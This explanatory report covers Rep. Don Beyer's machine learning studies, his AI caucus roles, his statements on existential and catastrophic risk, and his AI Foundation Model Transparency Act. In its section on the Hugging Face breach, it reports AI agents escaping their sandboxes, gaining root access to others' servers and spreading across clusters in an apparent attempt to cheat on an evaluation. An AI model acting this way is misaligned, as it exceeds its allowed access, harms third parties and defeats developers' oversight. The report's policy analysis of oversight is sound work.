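# Representative Don Beyer on AI existential risk: studies, public statements and bills

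## Beyer's machine learning studies and role in House AI policy

Don Beyer is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives from northern Virginia. He ran his family's car dealerships, served as Virginia's lieutenant governor from 1990 to 1998 and as US ambassador to Switzerland and Liechtenstein from 2009 to 2013, and entered the House in January 2015. In 2022, at 72, he enrolled part-time at George Mason University to study machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. He now co-chairs two groups of House members interested in AI and sponsors a bill on the transparency of large AI models.

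The warnings behind AI safety bills concern different kinds of risk. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. People who fear this from AI mostly worry about systems that permanently escape human control. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass casualties or the failure of critical infrastructure, that need not threaten humanity's survival. For example, a group might use AI to help make a pathogen that kills a great many people but comes nowhere near causing human extinction. Some politicians and reporters use "existential" more loosely, to describe mass unemployment or political disinformation.

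AI safety bills mostly apply to models, because a law has to apply to something more concrete than a risk. A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a large AI model that learns from broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it now.

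### The George Mason studies

Beyer told Nover in a 2024 interview, *Rep. Don Beyer goes back to school*, that his interest in AI began in the early 1980s, when he read and heard discussions of pattern recognition. He decided to enrol at George Mason University after visiting Mason Square, its Arlington campus, which is in his district. There he heard about the university's Institute for Digital Innovation and its plans for Fuse, a new technology building. He recalled asking, "Can I take courses here?" in a remark to the Washington Post that the university repeated in *Congressman Don Beyer, Mason student and lifelong learner*. He started in autumn 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release made AI a subject for all of Congress.

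Beyer had asked to study AI, but George Mason had no formal AI track and pointed him to machine learning instead, he told Federal News Network in an interview around mid-2023. The degree is a master's in computer science with a concentration in machine learning. The substitution made little difference, since nearly every system in the current policy debate is a product of machine learning. As an older Virginia taxpayer, he could have sat in on classes for free, but he paid tuition because he wanted the credit.

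Beyer took his first degree, in economics, at Williams College in 1972. In March 2023 he told WTOP, a Washington news station, that he needed "about seven prerequisites" in subjects he had never taken at college or had not studied since high school. By then he had worked through calculus and multivariable calculus, was taking discrete mathematics, and would start computer science classes in the autumn. He told Fox News that it was "sort of humbling" to need so much undergraduate work to qualify for a graduate programme.

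Machine learning uses this mathematics. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models, is essentially a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. To train one, a computer measures how wrong the network's output is, calculates how a small change in each number would affect the error, adjusts all the numbers to reduce it, and repeats. Calculating those effects takes multivariable calculus. Discrete mathematics covers logic, sets, counting and networks of connected points, and computer scientists use it to describe algorithms and prove things about them.

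Beyer took one class per semester, according to the Washington Post story that Techdirt quoted in *Congressman Moonlighting As A Master's Degree Student In AI*. The first courses were almost entirely online, but he had to take exams in the maths lab, where he showed identification and handed over his phone. From September 2023 he expected to attend in person twice a week during the day, because the computer lab was on campus. He did his homework on weekend mornings. In discrete mathematics, the professor would split the students into groups partway through class, and much younger classmates came over to help Beyer, sometimes when he didn't think he needed it.

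Beyer told Nover in 2024 that he was learning "mostly math and coding, so far". He said he felt much better prepared to legislate on AI. He was "not a fully trained computer scientist", but had "more than a generalist's understanding" of neural networks, large databases and the predictive and generative uses of computing. Klepper (2024) reported in *Car dealership owner turned politician goes back to college to study AI* that the classes had also taught him, by his account, about biased and unreliable data and about uses such as better cancer diagnosis. He said learning to code, with its step-by-step thinking, had changed "how you work a piece of legislation". His shorthand for a transparency bill then in draft, "Show Me Your Work", came from a habit in mathematics class.

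This is all Beyer's own account of what he learned, and the courses he named in these interviews are all in mathematics. They are good evidence of persistence and some ease with the technical material, but much weaker evidence that he understands how frontier models behave or fail, and he hasn't claimed otherwise. He told Federal News Network that he was not an AI policy expert but was "trying to become one", and he told Fox News that he wasn't taking the degree to "become the policy expert".

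The current status of Beyer's degree has to be inferred from several sources. In March 2023 he hoped to finish within three years, which would have meant early 2026. A few months later he was on his fifth course, with 11 to go, and expected to need about three and a half more years, which would have meant late 2026 or early 2027. Early in 2026 MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, still described him as a master's candidate in computer science. That May, *U.S. Congressman Beyer on AI challenges facing America and the World* (2026), an episode of the podcast Practical AI, introduced him as "an active Ph.D student". This is almost certainly a mistake, perhaps based on Beyer's own talk of going on to a doctorate, with suicide prevention as a possible subject.

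Beyer's office, the better authority, describes him as "currently attending" George Mason part-time for the master's in the biographical note to *Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (19 November 2026). The note is boilerplate, and the supporting news stories it links to date from 2022 and 2023, so it doesn't show how many courses remain. No source shows that Beyer has completed the degree.

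### Committees, caucuses and the task force

Beyer's most technical committee post came before the AI boom. In November 2022 he chaired the Space Subcommittee of the House Science Committee, according to George Mason University's *U.S. Rep. Beyer Talks Science, Technology, Policy in Class* (2022). He lost the chair in January 2023, when Republicans took control of the House, because the majority party holds every chair. The university's profile of him from that spring still listed him as chairing a Science subcommittee. He now sits on Ways and Means, which writes tax and trade law, and on the Joint Economic Committee, which studies the economy but cannot send bills to the floor. Neither committee would normally handle a bill to regulate AI developers.

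Beyer influences AI policy mostly through groups outside the committee system. The oldest is the Congressional AI Caucus, an informal, bipartisan group. It had about six members in 2022 and 40 by March 2023, when Beyer thought it might reach 100 by the summer. He was vice chair by December 2023 (Falls Church News-Press, *Beyer, Eshoo Introduce Landmark AI Regulation Bill*, 2023) and still held that title a year later (Falls Church News-Press, *Beyer*, 2024). By 2026 he was a co-chair. The caucus now lists four chairs: Democrats Beyer and Doris Matsui, and Republicans Michael McCaul and Jay Obernolte.

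A caucus can invite experts, brief members and their staff, and bring together people who might write a bill, but it cannot issue subpoenas or amend, pass or block legislation. Anna Eshoo, the California Democrat who was then co-chair of the AI Caucus, told Klepper that it gave lawmakers a "safe place" to ask basic questions. Its leaders introduce legislation as individual members, as Eshoo, McCaul, Beyer and Obernolte did in 2023 with the CREATE AI Act. The bill, which Barnabi described in *AI Caucus introduces legislation to 'spur groundbreaking scientific research'*, would set up shared national resources for AI research.

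In August 2023 Beyer also became one of five vice chairs of an AI working group in the New Democrat Coalition, a bloc of centrist House Democrats. The group, chaired by Derek Kilmer of Washington, was meant to develop policy with the Biden administration, outside groups and members of both parties, according to New Democrat Coalition's *New Dems Announce First Ever Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2023). A party group can influence what its members support, but it has no more formal power over a bill than the caucus does.

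The bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence had more weight because the leaders of both parties created it. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, announced it in February 2024 and appointed twelve members each, Beyer among them. Obernolte was chairman and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair. Its task was to explore how the US could keep its lead in AI while considering guardrails against "current and emerging threats", according to Rep. Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024). Beyer wrote at the time in the Falls Church News-Press (2024) that he expected it to take up safety and security, transparency, elections, the future of work, civil rights, health care and suicide prevention.

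The task force could recommend laws but not advance them. It delivered its report in December 2024, and Beyer welcomed it as a "roadmap for policymakers". But in early 2026, according to MeriTalk, he told a Washington conference that Congress had made little progress on AI since the report, apart from the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made fakes.

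Beyer's newest post is the one most directly concerned with catastrophic risk. On 19 November 2026 he, George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which they co-chair. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Whitesides, 2026) describes it as the first congressional caucus specifically on AI safety and security, and lists "catastrophic misuse" and "loss of control over advanced systems" among its concerns. The co-chairs cited incidents earlier in the year in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. The caucus plans to endorse bipartisan bills and to call in developers, experts and officials when similar incidents happen. It also aims to involve members who, largely like Beyer, sit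 outside the relevant committees. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) counts seven Republicans among the 26 founding members, which is notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI.

### How a House bill advances

The member who introduces a bill is its sponsor, and other members can sign on as cosponsors that day or later. Signing on only shows public support. It does not advance the bill or oblige the cosponsor to vote for it. Beyer's office calls him a "lead cosponsor" of some bills, including the CREATE AI Act. This informal term usually means a member who worked on or promoted the bill alongside its sponsor.

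The Speaker refers the bill to the committee or committees with jurisdiction over its subject, and most bills get no further. The committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing and then a markup, the session at which members amend the text and vote on it. If the committee approves the bill, the majority party's leaders decide whether the full House votes on it. A bill normally needs a simple majority, which is 218 votes if all 435 members vote. For bills with wide support, leaders can use a quicker procedure that allows no floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority.

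The Senate then has to pass the same text, and opponents there can usually force supporters to find 60 votes out of 100. The bill then goes to the president, whose veto Congress can override only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

A bill that hasn't passed by the end of a two-year Congress lapses, and its sponsor has to reintroduce it. Beyer first introduced the transparency bill in December 2023. He reintroduced it in 2026 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, as FedScoop reported in *Lawmakers want FTC to take on 'black box' AI foundation models*. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Beyer's office already refers to Jeffries as "Speaker-designate", so Democrats are preparing to take over the committee chairs and the floor schedule. Beyer said early in 2026 that if his party won the House, he would press the new speaker for more work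 on AI.

### Technical training and attention in the House

Beyer is unusual in Congress for studying computer science, but other members arrived with more training in it. Obernolte studied engineering and applied science at the California Institute of Technology, earned a master's in artificial intelligence at the University of California, Los Angeles, and started a video game company. Rep. Ted Lieu has a bachelor's degree in computer science from Stanford. In 2023 he introduced a resolution urging Congress to focus on regulating AI, which his *Leadership on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the first federal legislation written by AI. Both men finished their degrees decades ago, well before today's models existed, while Beyer started with less background and has been learning the subject as it changes.

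Beyer thinks few of his colleagues follow AI policy as closely as he does. At the 2026 conference that MeriTalk covered, he said, "My guess is that at 430 people, maybe 25 are paying attention" to it in a serious way, which would be about 6% of the House. He attributed this to a lack of technical backgrounds, not a lack of seriousness. Obernolte was more positive two years earlier, telling Klepper that he was "very pleasantly impressed" by how seriously members of both parties took their duty to understand AI. The new safety caucus started with 29 members, including co-chairs, which is close to Beyer's figure, but joining a caucus takes little effort, and some attentive members may have stayed out.

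How much this matters depends on where the other 400 or so members get their information. Members often vote on medical, financial and scientific questions they have no training in. They rely on expert staff and on bodies such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, as Klepper noted. In the same article, Kenneth Lowande, a University of Michigan political scientist who has studied expertise in Congress, described a less neutral source, the interest groups and lobbyists who are "banging down their door to give them briefings".

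## What Beyer has said about existential and catastrophic risk

In April 2024, after a class at George Mason, Beyer told Klepper of the Associated Press, "I tend to be an AI optimist." He predicted that within five, ten or twenty years AI would change people's lives in ways they could not imagine. He said, "There won't be robots with red eyes coming after us any time soon," but added that there were "other deeper existential risks that we need to pay attention to".

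The next sentence, in Klepper's words rather than Beyer's, gives as examples massive job losses, programs that return biased or inaccurate results, and deepfakes for use in political disinformation, scams or sexual exploitation. None of these serious harms is an existential risk in the strict sense.

The list may summarize a longer answer from Beyer, in which case he was using "existential" loosely, to mean something like "very serious". It may also be the reporter's attempt to make an abstract phrase concrete. The quotation's wording slightly favours a stricter meaning, because Beyer spoke of "other" existential risks right after mentioning killer robots, and "deeper" is an odd word for deepfakes. But one sentence in a news story isn't enough to know what he meant.

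Nover asked him more directly that year what concerned him most. Beyer said his "big concerns in the short run" were deepfakes, misinformation and the economic disruption of job displacement. This overlaps a good deal with the list in the Associated Press story, which makes it somewhat more likely that the list came from him. But "in the short run" implies that he had different long-run concerns, and the published interview moves on to European law without covering them. When asked whether Congress would follow the European Union's AI Act, he said he expected Congress to solve specific problems one at a time.

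### Statements from December 2024 to June 2026

When the House task force released its report in December 2024, Beyer called AI "one of the most pressing issues of our time" in a statement published in the Falls Church News-Press. He said he was proud that the report's warnings included a section on civil rights and civil liberties, covering harmful bias and discrimination. AI systems can cause these harms in ordinary use, for example when a company uses one to screen job applicants.

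In June 2025 Beyer was mostly concerned with getting bills moving. According to Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs* (2025), he said that members had reintroduced all their earlier AI proposals but that no committee had taken them up. He blamed the fight over government funding and President Trump's "One Big, Beautiful Bill," which had taken up the House's attention. He promoted the CREATE AI Act, which is about access to research tools and has little to do with catastrophic risk.

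Beyer spoke more about safety in December 2025, when Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He said the order tried to kill "responsible safety reforms passed by states" and would create a "lawless Wild West environment" that put Americans at risk, according to ALXnow's *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response To Trump's AI Order* (2025). "At risk" could mean anything from fraud to mass casualties. He was clearer that states should be free to set guardrails while Congress had none of its own.

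Beyer again called himself an "AI optimist" at a Punchbowl News conference in Washington in the first half of 2026, but said he was pessimistic about Congress. MeriTalk reported that he listed climate change, immigration, Social Security and the debt as problems Congress couldn't handle, and asked why it would "magically" manage a good framework for AI. He also made a practical argument against preemption (federal law or policy overriding state law), saying that when states legislate, "we understand what works and what doesn't work".

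An optimist of this kind can still fear an existential risk. Someone might think that AI will most likely make life much better but has a 5% chance of ending in disaster, which would be an enormous risk to run with everyone's lives. Beyer hasn't given such a probability in these interviews, so we can infer something from "AI optimist" about the outcome he expects, but very little about how much weight he gives to the worst one.

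In June 2026, Beyer said that the risks from frontier models and their "advanced cyber capabilities" were "real and demand serious attention" (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response to Trump's Latest AI Executive Order*). Later that month, he told the local news site ARLnow that the Trump administration was doing little to protect the public from these risks.

### The response to Jacob Coxon's resignation

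On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the company. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, and said the two were more focused on beating each other than on acting responsibly, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. The dangers he described included attacks on critical infrastructure and "extinction-level bioweapons", according to WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026).

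Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his equity in the company. Several people who still worked there supported him. Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, and that this "could happen in the next few years". Evan Hubinger agreed that AI could kill everyone, but he thought the risk from present models was low, in a comment quoted by the news site Common Dreams. He worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

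So the warnings were about existential risk in the strict sense, mainly from systems that did not yet exist. Beyer responded the next day. The political blog Blue Virginia published his comments, and lowkell (2026), in *Rep. Don Beyer (D-VA08), an Expert on AI, Echoes Warnings*, highlighted his reference to "potential systemic and civilizational risks". Beyer also called for a "sense of urgency" and said that "doing nothing on AI is unacceptable and dangerous".

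Given the occasion, this is the closest he has come in these statements to talking about human extinction, but the phrase is broader. A systemic risk usually spreads through connected systems, as when one bank's failure brings down others. A civilizational risk threatens organised society as a whole. It could mean extinction, or a collapse from which the survivors eventually rebuild, which would be catastrophic but not necessarily existential.

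Beyer was also describing other people's warnings, and he could take them seriously enough to demand action without agreeing with their forecasts. Coxon gave a deadline, the end of the decade, but the words lowkell highlighted contain no date or probability. The blog presents Beyer as an AI expert, a description he had turned down in 2023. His response is better read as a politician's judgement that Congress should act than as a second technical opinion on whether Coxon was right.

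Solender found that dozens of Beyer's colleagues, mostly Democrats, made the same judgement that week and called for urgent action, though they disagreed about what it should be. Ted Lieu promoted his bill to require a "kill switch" that a person could use to shut down an AI system. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Nathaniel Moran, who would launch the safety caucus with Beyer two months later, was more cautious, writing that "we need AI to flourish" and asking for prudent policymaking.

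A senior Democrat on one House committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender "I think he's wrong" about Coxon, and said people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. The lawmaker still thought Congress needed a better grip on AI. Republican leaders showed no sign of treating the matter as urgent, and the House was due to sit for only four more days before the November election.

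### The Hugging Face breach and the letter to House leaders

On 16 September Beyer and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent a letter to Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. Eight other members signed it: the Republicans Jay Obernolte of California, Scott Franklin of Florida and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, and the Democrats Ted Lieu, Sara Jacobs, Gabe Amo, Valerie Foushee and Veronica Escobar. Obernolte's signature probably mattered most to Republicans, since he had chaired the task force and was leading work on a national AI framework.

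The main incident behind the letter happened that summer, while OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on experimental AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks by running commands and using other software. The agents were supposed to work in closed environments, without normal internet access or free communication with one another. They got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, as Gatz recounted in *Beyer Sounds Alarm as VA Retreats From Surveillance* (2026). There they ran their own code on dozens of servers and gained "root" access (full control) to one, before spreading across several clusters of computers. OpenAI eventually traced the activity to its own models and called it a "warning shot for us and for the world".

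According to Rep. George Whitesides, the break-in was an attempt to cheat on an evaluation, and no human had directed it. That makes the incident a real but limited loss of control. The agents did what their developer had tried to prevent, on someone else's computers, and OpenAI had to work out afterwards that its own models were responsible. But the damage was to computer systems, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents sought power or meant anyone harm.

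The breach is indirect evidence about existential risk. It showed that containment can fail in practice and that agents can treat a security barrier as one more obstacle to a high score. People who fear extinction expect much more capable systems to do the same in ways that nobody can reverse. Whether that happens depends on how capable and how well aligned future systems are, and a breach that OpenAI could trace and investigate doesn't settle the question.

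The signers focused mostly on harms close to the breach itself. They wanted Congress to act on "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur", and were most concerned about incidents that could threaten critical infrastructure, the financial system and other institutions Americans depend on. These are catastrophic risks rather than existential ones. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) does use the phrase "existential risks", but in the press release's own description of warnings from AI companies' leaders and researchers. None of the passages that Trahan's office and Gatz quoted from the letter contains the word "existential", so the release is poor evidence that Beyer, let alone all ten signers, was warning of extinction.

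Their request was mostly procedural. They wanted the House to "immediately" take up legislation to strengthen AI oversight, security and transparency. They wrote that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills and that others were ready for committees to consider. The request went to the right people, but the House had almost no working days left before the election. Trahan's office used the same press release to promote the FRONTIER Act, her bill with Obernolte.

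The signers also complained that serious questions remained open months after the incidents began, and that "we are relying on AI labs for insight into what happened". Public descriptions of the breach disagree on how many agents took part. Rep. George Whitesides referred to one, and WPLG to thousands. Whitesides's wording may just be loose, but outsiders can't easily check.

This is arguably the letter's strongest point, because it holds whatever one thinks of the extinction warnings. A company that has just had an embarrassing failure also decides which logs to release and how to describe them. Congress may do too little if the company plays the failure down, or respond to the wrong danger if it exaggerates how powerful its models are, which can be good for business. Lawmakers would be better off with evidence from someone other than the developer, and Gatz noted that Beyer had repeatedly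 pushed for independent evaluation of powerful models.

### Trump's "hoax" post and the argument from China

Trump had rejected the idea two days before the letter. In a post on 14 September, he called fears of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a "HOAX" and claimed there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and the data centres that run it. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Gatz reported that Trump's case relied heavily on competition with China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), published the day before the letter, described Congress as lacking consensus and Trump as still opposed to regulation.

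The argument from China doesn't depend on the "hoax" claim, since someone could think advanced AI is very dangerous and still oppose restrictions on American companies. On this view, rules would slow American developers but not Chinese ones, so a rival government would end up with the most powerful systems, and the world might be no safer. The strength of this argument depends on the rule. The United States could lose its lead if it alone paused for a long time. A requirement to report serious incidents, or to let outsiders test a model before release, would probably delay developers much less.

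In the published passages, Beyer and his co-signers answered the "hoax" claim only implicitly. They based their case on a breach that OpenAI itself had acknowledged, so a reader who thinks extinction is science fiction could still agree with them. They also wrote that the incidents had "profound implications for economic and national security", and Trump's China argument rests on the same concerns. An American model that attacks American companies is a security problem even if the United States is winning the race. This is a good reason to reject having no rules at all, but it doesn't resolve the harder disagreement about how much delay is worth accepting for more safety.

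### A change of emphasis

Beyer returned to the subject on 19 November at the launch of the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. In his statement, which Rep. George Whitesides published, he said that cyberattacks involving AI agents and warnings from people inside the companies showed that "the risks are real and growing". He said Congress could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before adopting safeguards, and promised to work on legislation for oversight, security and transparency, the same three aims as in the letter. The phrases "loss of control" and "catastrophic misuse" come from elsewhere in the press release. The caucus's summary of its aims, which Smalley quoted, includes the more familiar worry that AI tools have greatly reduced the skill hackers need, which puts infrastructure, personal data and the financial sector at risk.

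He opened the November statement by saying that AI had "immense potential to improve our lives", much as he had in 2024. He already believed in 2024 that there were "deeper existential risks", though it is unclear what he meant by that. By November he had changed which harms he raised first, from deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs to cyberattacks and catastrophe, and how urgently he raised them. This change began before the September panic, since his June statements on frontier models came before both the Hugging Face breach in July and Coxon's resignation.

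Some of the difference comes from the occasions. In 2024 Beyer was answering reporters' open questions and speaking for himself. In 2026 he was mostly reacting to particular events, often in prepared statements and in one case in a letter with nine other signers. A letter like that tends to use language a cautious Republican can accept, so it is weak evidence of how likely Beyer himself thinks the worst outcomes are.

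It would be easier to show that Beyer changed his view if he had given a probability of extinction in 2024 and a higher one later, or had taken back his remark about robots, but he does neither in these statements. The events of 2026 didn't prove the remark wrong, because it was about robots hunting people down, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were programs running on servers.

Beyer told Nover in 2024 that Congress was likely to proceed in small steps. In June 2026 he told ARLnow that it should set "clear, comprehensive standards" for evaluating and releasing models. These statements don't necessarily show a change in his approach to legislation, because in the first he was predicting what Congress would do and in the second he was describing what he wanted it to do.

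## The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act

Beyer's main AI bill would require developers of large AI models to disclose how they train and test them. He introduced it with Anna Eshoo on 22 December 2023, as H.R. 6881, and reintroduced a heavily revised version with Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs on 26 March 2026, as H.R. 8094. The first version was mostly about bias, accuracy and copyright. The second has much more on weapons and critical infrastructure, although Beyer still promoted it mainly as consumer protection.

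### The 2023 version

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023) opens with findings about copyright lawsuits, such as Getty Images' suit against Stability AI. It then attributes inaccurate and biased answers partly to limited training data and a lack of disclosure, with examples from facial recognition, health, loans and housing. In their press release, published by the Falls Church News-Press, Beyer and Eshoo said the bill would help users judge whether to trust a model and help copyright owners decide whether to take action.

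The FTC would have had nine months to write the rules, after consulting the Register of Copyrights and others. It would only have had to "consider" the bill's list of possible disclosures. That list touched on catastrophic risk by including test results on ten sensitive topics, two of which were cybersecurity and "biological or chemical synthesis", but the FTC could have chosen not to require those results.

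In May 2024 Beyer used a dispute between Scarlett Johansson and OpenAI to promote the bill. Johansson had said that "Sky", a voice in an OpenAI product, sounded so much like her that close friends could not tell the difference. OpenAI replied that the voice belonged to another actress. Beyer said in a press release, *Beyer Bill Would Answer Questions About Possible Use Of Scarlett Johansson's Voice*, that his bill "would ensure that those questions are answered" (ARLnow). This claim was too strong, because the FTC might have required only a general account of training data, and a line such as "recordings by professional actors" would not have shown whether OpenAI chose an actress for her resemblance to Johansson. Still, the example suited the bill's backers at the time, who included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Authors Guild and Universal Music.

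### How the 2026 version would work

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the FTC a year from enactment to write the rules, in consultation with NIST, the Commerce Department and the White House science office. The rules would apply 90 days after that. Developers could therefore go about 15 months without any duties under the law. By then, the models that were at the frontier when it passed would probably be well behind newer ones.

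Each covered company would publish some information on its website and file some with the FTC. The FTC would run a central web page with much the same public information in a machine-readable format, so outsiders could compare models without searching each company's site. Companies could keep sensitive or personal data, and details whose disclosure would weaken a model's cybersecurity, in the private filing.

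A company could meet some or all of these duties with a system card, a document that many developers already publish with a new model to describe its tests and risks. The card would have to contain what the FTC requires. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said in *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that companies such as OpenAI and Google already document their models to some extent and that the bill would standardize the practice.

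The FTC would enforce the rules as it enforces its existing ones against unfair or deceptive business practices, which allow it to seek civil penalties. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the bill creates no new penalties. The FTC would have to give a company at least two weeks' notice that the law covers it before acting against it, and small or new businesses would get a single three-month period without penalties, as FedScoop also reported.

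The 2023 version authorized $10 million for the FTC's first year and $3 million for each later year. The 2026 version authorizes no funding, so the agency would have to do harder technical work with its existing budget unless Congress provided money another way.

### Disclosures about catastrophic risk

The 2026 version replaces "consider" with "shall include", which turns the list of disclosures from a suggestion into a minimum. Much of it still concerns training data, supported languages and the like. These are the parts that bear on catastrophic risk:

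- the model's test results, and the precautions it takes, on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, national security and threats to critical infrastructure
- the limitations and risks that the developer foresees
- how the developer monitors for adverse incidents and responds to them
- the computing power used to train and run the model.

The 2026 version of the bill adds radiological and nuclear weapons, national security, critical infrastructure and incident monitoring to what the 2023 version covered. But Beyer's explanation of the bill hardly changed. His statement in *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) repeats most of what he said in 2023 and gives the same examples of harm: rejected housing and loan applications and faulty medical decisions. Of the three,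 only Jacobs and Lawler mentioned national security.

Published test results could reduce catastrophic risk indirectly. If a developer reported that its new model gave substantial help with a pathogen and that its safeguards often failed, researchers could check the finding, customers could switch to a competitor and Congress would have evidence to act on. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, told Bloomberg Government that transparency gives companies a reason to "race to the top" on safety.

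How well this works depends on the tests, which the bill describes loosely. It asks for performance "under evaluation, either self-driven or through audit", so developers could evaluate their own models. It doesn't clearly require any particular test, and a developer that hadn't tested for a dangerous ability would have little to report about it.

The bill's twelve sensitive topics do not include loss of human control, the main existential worry about AI. A developer might discuss it under "foreseen risks" or when describing how it wants the model to behave, but could largely decide how much to write. The item on incidents covers a company's procedures for handling them, and does not expressly require the company to report that one has happened. The bill would therefore have helped only a little in September 2026, when Beyer and his co-signers complained that Congress was relying on AI labs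 to explain the Hugging Face breach.

### Which companies the bill covers

Both versions apply to foundation models, which they define partly as models with roughly a billion or more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Their tests for which providers have duties are quite different.

| | 2023 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Risky capability | Necessary in every case | Enough by itself |
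| Monthly users | Over 30,000 | Over 10 million |
| Monthly outputs | Over 100,000 | No threshold |
| Monthly downloads | No threshold | Over 10 million |
| Training compute | No threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations |

The 2026 version can cover models with few users, even though its user threshold is more than 300 times higher. The 2023 version applied only to models that had a risky capability and also enough users or outputs, while the 2026 version applies to any model that meets one of four triggers. It therefore covers a model with a dangerous ability and only 500 users, which the 2023 version probably would not have covered.

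The capability trigger applies to a model that shows, or could easily be modified to show, high performance at tasks that could pose a significant risk to security, the economy, consumer protection, civil rights, or public health or safety. It applies even if the developer adds filters that block dangerous requests.

Suppose a startup offers a single model, which it trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 80% of the compute threshold. If 15 million people use the model each month, the bill covers the startup because of its users. If only 2 million do, and few people download the model, the bill covers the startup only if the capability trigger applies. Now suppose the startup uses another 3 × 10²⁵ operations for further training. The bill counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as the original run, so the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the startup is covered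 regardless of how many users it has.

The answer would be different for a large lab, because the triggers determine whether a *company* is covered, and a covered company has to give information on "each foundation model" it provides. On a literal reading, a lab with one chatbot that has more than 10 million users would have to give information on all its other released models too.

The bill's compute threshold of 10²⁶ (100 trillion trillion) operations now looks too high. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year used less than this, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Many used "considerably less", according to the passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). According to the same post, Anthropic clarified that the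 figure includes reinforcement learning, so it is comparable to the bill's count. One reply to the post suggests that Anthropic's very largest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations can miss capable models if it is the only test, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June 2026. It expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most developers because it believes it trains models more efficiently.

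Beyer's bill has three other triggers, and at least one of them would very likely cover Anthropic. The bill could miss a newer company with an efficient, dangerous model and few customers. Before such a company launches its first product, it has no users or downloads to count, and if it used little compute to train the model, only the capability trigger is left. That trigger is the vaguest of the four, because the bill doesn't explain how to measure a "significant risk" or who decides in a borderline case. A company might learn that it was covered only when the FTC wrote to it.

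The FTC could lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵ by regulation. The clause that allows this also lets the agency adjust a threshold for "monthly output instances" that no longer exists. This wording is left over from 2023 and is attached by mistake to what is now the capability trigger. A committee could easily fix it and clarify how the trigger is supposed to work.

### Open-source, redacted and unreleased models

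Under the 2023 version, the FTC would have considered whether to treat open-source models separately. The 2026 version exempts any "fully open-source" model but doesn't define the term. On a strict reading, a developer would qualify only by releasing the model's weights (its trained parameters), code and training data, which few companies do. If releasing the weights is enough, a company could avoid every disclosure requirement by letting anyone download its model.

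The download trigger supports the strict reading, because it would have little purpose if every downloadable model were exempt. But even full openness isn't a good substitute for the disclosures on weapons and cyberattacks. Outsiders could inspect the training data and run their own tests, but they still wouldn't know what the developer had found, and users can often remove the safeguards from a model they run themselves.

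Companies could also redact what they publish to protect their own security, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal law, as long as they briefly identify and justify each redaction. Some redactions are sensible, since a detailed report on how a model helped with a nerve agent could be dangerous. But companies could also redact what they send to the FTC, which might receive a report with the most important pages blacked out and have to use its general investigative powers to get the rest.

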